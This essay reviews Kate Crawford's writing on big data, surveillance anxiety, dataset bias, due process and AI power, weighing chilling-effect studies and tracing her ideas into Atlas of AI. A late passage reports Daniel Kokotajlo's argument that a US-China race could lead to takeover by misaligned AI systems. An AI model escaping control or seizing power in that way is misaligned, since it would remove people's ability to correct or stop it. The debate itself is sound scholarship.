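Several researchers have tested whether the revelations of June 2013 changed people's behaviour. For *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, a Pew Research Center report, Shelton, Rainie and Madden (2015) surveyed 475 American adults between November 2014 and January 2015, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. Of the 87 percent who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 34 percent had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. Most steps were modest, such as changing privacy settings on social media (17 percent) or avoiding certain terms online (13 percent). Overall, 52 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned about surveillance of Americans' communications and 46 percent were not. Many people were anxious, but the public as a whole did not want above all to disappear.

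Surveys depend on people remembering and reporting what they did. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked instead at Google's figures for 282 search terms in eleven countries, which independent raters had scored for sensitivity. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, describes a "small but definite" fall in American searches for terms that might interest the government, while searches in general kept increasing. It says the headline that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words was wildly exaggerated. A later draft of the study put the fall for privacy-sensitive terms at about 5 percent. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts", though users abroad did. Americans therefore seem to have worried fairly specifically about the government,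 rather than feeling the general fear of exposure that Crawford describes.

The largest effect comes from Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, who counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles that matched the "terrorism" keywords on a Department of Homeland Security monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". His model splits the series at June 2013:

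views = β₀ + β₁ × (month) + β₂ × (1 after the revelations, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the revelations) + error

Here β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the existing trend. If the news scared readers away, β₂ should be negative, and if it kept driving more of them away, β₃ should be negative too.

Views fell immediately by about 30 percent. Penney then removed the article on Hamas, whose readership had risen sharply during two wars in Gaza. Without it, the immediate fall was just under 25 percent, and views that had been rising by about 41,000 a month began falling by about 26,000 a month. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 percent of its views in the same month, so roughly ten points of the drop could be due to the surveillance news.

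Penney also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles, whose views fell by about 26 percent, with articles about domestic security agencies. Views of the security articles fell by 19 percent in one version of the model and 7 percent in another. Neither fall was statistically significant, while the fall for the terrorism articles was, but that doesn't prove that the two groups differ. The model also doesn't account for the time of year, so the start of the summer holidays could explain part of the drop. The lasting decline appears only when the Hamas article is excluded. The study is decent evidence of an immediate effect but weaker evidence of a lasting one.

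Penney asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the "unlikely" side. This fits the other results, in which a minority of people change their behaviour and most do not.

### Does the loop get stronger?

Crawford's argument ends with a feedback loop. As people look for ways to blend in, from "normcore dressing" to "hardcore encryption", the watchers develop more intrusive techniques, which makes people hide more. She thinks the fears grow each time this repeats.

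The studies support one part of this, that news of surveillance makes some people more careful. But Mary Madden, one of the Pew researchers, told NPR that some people avoided tools such as encryption because "they don't want to appear suspicious". The fear of standing out that Crawford describes leads these people to hide less. Encrypting email differs from dressing plainly because it can draw attention to the person who does it.

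There is less evidence that hiding by the public causes more intrusive collection. In 2012 GCHQ noted that British police faced "a significant decline" in their ability to intercept communications, because people were moving from phone calls to internet services. It had already built a programme, MILKWHITE, that gave police and other agencies access to its huge stores of data about online activity, including the use of WhatsApp and Facebook. The authorities were responding to a change in public behaviour, but most people presumably moved to WhatsApp because it was cheap and convenient, rather than to hide. Some intelligence targets did hide, by encrypting messages and switching phone numbers, as an NSA official complained in 2011. All of this happened before Snowden's leaks, so the public's reaction to them can't have caused it.

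Even if both links exist, the loop need not keep growing. Suppose that a 10 percent increase in collection makes people hide 5 percent more, and a 5 percent increase in hiding leads agencies to collect another 4 percent. Each turn is then 0.4 times the size of the one before, and the increases in collection add up to about 17 percent and stop. That factor must be above 1 for each turn to be stronger than the last, as Crawford claims. None of these studies measured it, since they all looked at the public's response to one set of revelations. The factor may well be small, because most surveillance is secret and people can't react to what they don't know about.

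### Missing from one record, over-recorded in another

The same poor person can be missing from some data sets and closely tracked in others, so Crawford's two essays are compatible on this point, though they seem to disagree. "The Hidden Biases in Big Data" covers how the poor are left out, and "The Anxieties of Big Data" describes their purchases and movements as more closely watched than anyone else's. For example, a woman without a smartphone sends no pothole reports to the city, but her benefit card records each carton of milk she buys.

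The difference lies in how people get into the data. They enter Twitter's records by choosing to use Twitter and an app's records by owning the right phone, so wealthier people are over-represented. They enter welfare records because they need money, and police records partly because officers patrol where they live, so poorer people are over-represented. Both are selection bias, but in opposite directions. If 1,000 offences take place in each of two districts, and police record 30 percent in the poor district but only 10 percent in the rich one, the poor district will appear to have three times as much crime.

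How gaps or surpluses in data affect people depends on how officials use the data. When a city uses data to allocate services, people missing from it lose out because the city doesn't repair streets that nobody has reported. Police use of data to decide where to patrol harms the people who appear in it, especially if extra patrols produce more records that seem to justify further patrols. Benefit checks carry both risks, since a poor family must be in the records to receive anything, but each purchase or change of address recorded there can give an official a reason to question the claim.

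Crawford's wish to make missing communities visible is good for road repairs but dangerous when applied to policing, where fairness may require recording less about the poor. Separating the two uses doesn't always resolve the conflict, because data don't always stay with the officials who first collected them. Through MILKWHITE, GCHQ gave London's police and the tax authority access to records it had gathered for intelligence purposes.

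## What carried over into her arguments about AI and power

After 2014 Crawford turned from big data to artificial intelligence. She is now a professor at the University of Southern California and, according to her website, leads Knowing Machines, a lab that investigates how developers train AI systems. Her best-known book, *Atlas of AI* (2021), describes AI as an industry that runs on minerals, labour and data and mostly serves people who already have power. Only parts of that argument go back to the two essays.

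### Data sets as human products

If people design data sets, as Crawford argued in the Harvard Business Review essay, they can also document the design. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which lists Crawford last of seven authors, proposes that every data set for machine learning come with a datasheet, like those electronics makers publish for their components. A datasheet records who made the data set and why, who paid for it, what it contains, how its makers collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses suit it, and who will distribute and maintain it.

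Some of the questions in a datasheet resemble Crawford's complaints about Twitter data. A dataset's makers must state whether it contains every case or only a sample, whether the sample represents the larger group (in geographic coverage, for example), and how they checked. They must also describe any subpopulations the data identify, and state whether the people recorded knew about the collection and agreed to it. Datasheets would make it routine to state plainly what a dataset covers, as Crawford had wanted researchers to do in 2013.

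Gebru and colleagues tried out the questions on two well-known data sets, one of faces and one of film reviews, and then on product teams at two large American technology companies. The product teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when they had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. By January 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets internally. Gebru and colleagues admit that datasheets don't fully solve the problem of bias, because nobody can foresee every use of a data set and finding a bias often requires demographic details that the makers lack. They also note that disclosure may expose a company to legal risk. A company with something to hide therefore has the most reason not to fill in the form.

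*Atlas of AI* gives less attention to documentation. Its chapter on data begins with police mug shots that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, supplied for training face recognition. According to a summary on HASTAC, an academic network, Crawford uses them to show how pictures of particular people become mere infrastructure. The Computer History Museum's *Mining More Than Data* adds that the people in the pictures could not consent, and that engineers tend to use such collections as "ground truth" without examining their contents. The chapter on classification returns to the claim of objectivity. Crawford objects to a technical worldview that makes "a form of singular objectivity" out of complex cultural materials, in a passage quoted in HASTAC's review, *Kate Crawford's "Atlas of AI"*.

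The mug shots raise a different problem from the flood tweets, which left people out. Adding more faces might make the data more representative, but it would also put more people into a system they never agreed to join.

### Harmful predictions

Between the two essays, Crawford began working on a legal remedy. *Big Data and Due Process* (2014), which she wrote with the New York University law professor Jason Schultz, starts from a well-known case in which the retailer Target used customers' purchases to guess which of them were pregnant, then used the guesses for marketing. Target had never collected information about anyone's pregnancy, so privacy rules about collecting data didn't require it to notify the customers or ask their consent. Crawford and Schultz call the result a "predictive privacy harm", which can occur whether the guess is right or wrong. Crawford soon afterwards called the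 worry about both possibilities "surveillant anxiety".

Crawford and Schultz want to protect people when private companies use big data to judge them. Their remedy adapts procedural due process, the American constitutional rule that a government must give people notice and a hearing before an impartial judge when it takes away their liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials in New York could stop someone's welfare payments.

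If an employer used search histories to predict which applicants would do a job well, it would have to tell every applicant. An applicant could then examine the data and the logic behind the prediction, and correct mistakes. If trade secrets prevented this, a neutral body such as the Federal Trade Commission could examine the system instead. The employer would also need to keep an audit trail of the data and the algorithm behind each decision. The protection would be strongest for serious matters such as health and policing, and weakest for advertising.

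This doesn't work for people who never learn that a company has judged them, such as someone who never sees a loan offer. For them, Crawford and Schultz suggest audits by public agencies or a right to sue for damages fixed by statute.

Crawford and Schultz's October 2013 draft cites "The Hidden Biases in Big Data" on bias in data sets, and argues that big data must include all appropriate inputs equally "to overcome any signal problems". But the remedy suits people with too many records better than people with too few. If a city's pothole data omit a street, its residents have no prediction about themselves to contest. Hearings are also easiest to use for people with time, confidence and perhaps a lawyer, so poorer people would probably gain more from the audits.

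The idea that harm falls on the least powerful is clearest in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), a *Nature* article Crawford wrote with the law professor Ryan Calo. They report that in some settings the downsides of AI "disproportionately affect groups that are already disadvantaged". One of their examples is ProPublica's finding that software for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. They apply the signal problem to AI when they ask researchers to study how communities' differing access to information, wealth and basic services shapes the data that AI systems learn from.

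Their best example of a gap in the data comes from medicine. A system for predicting complications from pneumonia advised doctors to send asthma patients home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records of people who needed further care. More records from the same hospital would have led to the same mistake, and catching it required someone who knew how the hospital treated patients with asthma.

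Crawford and Calo call for "social-systems analysis", which would examine an AI system's effects on everyone at every stage, from conception to regulation. They also want people to ask whether a system should exist at all, a question that better sampling can't answer.

### From anxious analysts to powerful institutions

In *Asking the Oracle* (2016), Crawford describes searching the Snowden archive on an offline computer. She cites her earlier writing for the claim that anxiety about missing crucial data grew with the intelligence network. Her evidence is better than it was in 2014. One internal memo compares analysts to climbers with "summit fever", who press on up Everest in dangerous weather because they have already invested so much. Its author thought analysts found it hard to turn off a database for the same reason. Reluctance to abandon an investment is a different motive from fear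 of missing something, and it may explain more of the collecting.

Crawford also treats the slides more cautiously. The NSA promised that its Treasure Map programme would map every device on the internet, but she notes that the presentation "reads a lot like a sales pitch" and that teams inside the agencies compete for funding. The same caution would have improved her reading of Squeaky Dolphin. She is now less concerned with how analysts feel than with what their institutions want. One document includes a proposal to "aggressively pursue legal authorities" suited to the information age, which she takes to mean changing the laws to fit the tools.

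The chapter on the state in *Atlas of AI* returns to the Snowden documents and also discusses companies that work for governments. It covers Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse images, and the Google employees who objected to their part in it. Crawford's target also widened from the NSA to the AI industry. She described Treasure Map as the NSA's "God's-eye view" in 2016, and by 2021, according to the reading notes *Kate Crawford (2021) — In Atlas of AI*, she was describing the AI industry as building "a centralized God's-eye view of human movement, communication, and labor".

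### Mines, energy and labour

The essays contain almost nothing of the material argument at the centre of *Atlas of AI*. The book's first two chapters deal with lithium mining, Amazon's warehouses and the online workers who do small tasks for low pay. Crawford writes that the cloud is made of "rocks and lithium brine and crude oil", in a passage copied into Philobiblon's *Notes from Kate Crawford's Atlas of AI*. A data set that represented everyone perfectly and revealed no secrets would resolve the concerns raised in both essays, but it could still depend on a polluting mine.

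This part of the book draws on other work. Crawford wrote a 2014 paper on labour and the iPhone with Jack Qiu and Melissa Gregg. In 2018 she and the artist Vladan Joler published *Anatomy of an AI System*, a map of the labour, data and natural resources behind a single Amazon Echo speaker.

### From better research to limits on power

In April 2013 Crawford mainly wanted researchers to improve their research by adding depth to their data. By 2018 she thought this was not enough. "There is no quick technical fix to bias," she said on a podcast from Microsoft Research (2018). The tempting solutions she rejected included trying to "boost signal", which is the obvious cure for a signal problem but ignores the social history that produced the data. Writing in *Nature* in 2019, she called for a halt to facial recognition until governments regulated it. The same year she and Schultz published "AI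 Systems As State Actors", which argues that companies supplying AI for government decisions should sometimes be bound by the constitution, as governments are.

Crawford's earlier and later concerns overlapped more than these dates suggest. The due process draft, which proposed a legal remedy, came only six months after the Harvard Business Review essay. She also kept working on research methods, and in 2024 she and Will Orr published seven recommendations for building better data sets. She added limits on companies and states to her earlier remedy of better research methods. Combining the two is sensible, but it leaves her relying on governments to restrain the companies that help them watch people.

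### Foundation or hindsight

Anyone who reads the essays after *Atlas of AI* will notice the themes that carried over into her later work and skip those that didn't, such as normcore. Around 2014 Crawford also wrote about emoji, the dating app Grindr and the buttons for reporting offensive posts. If she had later written a famous book about content moderation, readers would now trace it to the article on those buttons.

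Other scholars were working on the same problems. Crawford and Schultz credit Daniel Steinbock, who wrote about data mining and due process in 2005, and Danielle Citron, whose work on automated government decisions gave them the idea of an audit trail. Kerr and Earle's *Prediction, Preemption, Presumption*, written in September 2013, argues that big data's predictions threaten due process and the presumption of innocence. *The Scored Society* similarly argues for safeguards against automated scoring.

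As alternatives to datasheets, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed "data statements" for language data in 2018, and another team proposed a "nutrition label" for data sets. Timnit Gebru, the first author of the datasheets paper, wanted datasheets because she and Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial software for classifying gender was nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33 percent on darker-skinned women.

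Other scholars also criticize corporate power. *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (Couldry and Mejias, 2026) links AI to colonialism through the extraction of data. Couldry had contributed to a 2014 collection on big data that Crawford edited with Mary Gray, so the two lines of thought ran in parallel but had some contact.

Crawford's references show that some ideas carried over. The due process draft cites the first essay by name, and "Asking the Oracle" refers to her earlier writing on analysts' anxiety. The essays' only link to datasheets is a close resemblance, and her writing about mines lacks even that. Since the first essay largely restated her 2012 paper with boyd, the essays were probably more a stage in her thinking than its foundation, and something like datasheets and data due process would likely have appeared without them.

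### Her present views and the case for putting capable AI first

*AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill* (Ahmed, 2026) reports what Crawford said at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026. She called the history of the word "intelligence" troubled because people had used it to rank human beings. In her view, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are "completely different" from human intelligence and amount to "statistical probability at scale". She thinks they could be very useful, but that they upend privacy and open new routes for attack. She asked what the red lines should be for agents on the battlefield. Designers, deployers and customers now pass responsibility to one another, and she expects regulators to demand a clear chain of accountability. She said history is partly about "who has the power to set the rules".

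She did not discuss superintelligence there. Her argument about it comes from the article with Calo, which described fears about AI's future as a distraction from the harm existing systems do. Crawford and Calo quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that the real problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

Some of Crawford's allies go further. Duran (2026), introducing his interview with Gebru in *The real danger of AI*, asks whether the superintelligence story is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power. The AI Now Institute's *Press* page describes its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Crawford co-founded the institute, but neither statement is hers.

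Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, makes the opposing case in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He argues that artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2029, and that a race between the United States and China could lead to a takeover by AI systems that nobody has managed to align with human goals. If he is right, the danger is not a distraction from harm to the powerless, because they would lose everything along with everyone else, and an audit or hearing afterwards would not help them.

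This reply is a strong one to the 2016 article. Computers are no longer "too stupid", and the article offers no evidence that worrying about future systems drew attention away from present ones. Crawford and Calo also wanted an analysis of "all the possible effects of AI systems on all parties", which should include losing control of them. Whether companies profit from talk of superintelligence has little bearing on whether the risk is real.

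The reply doesn't answer Crawford's question about who sets the rules, because even a perfectly obedient AI would serve whoever gave it orders. The disagreement is about whether anyone will be able to give an AI orders that it obeys. A chain of accountability can identify the person responsible for an agent, but it protects people only if that person can stop the agent.

### What large-scale training changed

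Training on very large data sets has since produced highly capable AI systems, which write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks with little help. This counts against the sceptical side of Crawford's 2013 argument, which treated faith in the size of data sets largely as a myth. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger look better on this point, since the advantage of size they saw in Google's translations has extended far beyond translation. The phrase "statistical probability at scale" may describe how the systems work, but it doesn't limit what they can do.

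Anderson was partly right as well, since nobody had to write a theory of grammar into these systems. But the data still wasn't enough on its own. Developers make the data sets by choosing and filtering the text, and then use people's judgements and further training to shape how the systems behave.

A system's capability also doesn't show that its data represents everybody. A mathematical proof is valid no matter who wrote the training text, and a computer can check it. A computer can't do the same for a system's account of what the residents of a poor district need, if few of them have written anything online. A more capable system may make up for some of the missing data by guessing better from similar places or asking the residents better questions, but someone still has to find out whether its guesses are right.

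Scale has also made Crawford's questions about consent and control harder to answer. Gebru and colleagues warned that people who assemble data from websites often have no way to request consent or learn who is in the data. Developers now train their largest systems on this kind of data, and most of the people whose words it contains were never asked for consent.
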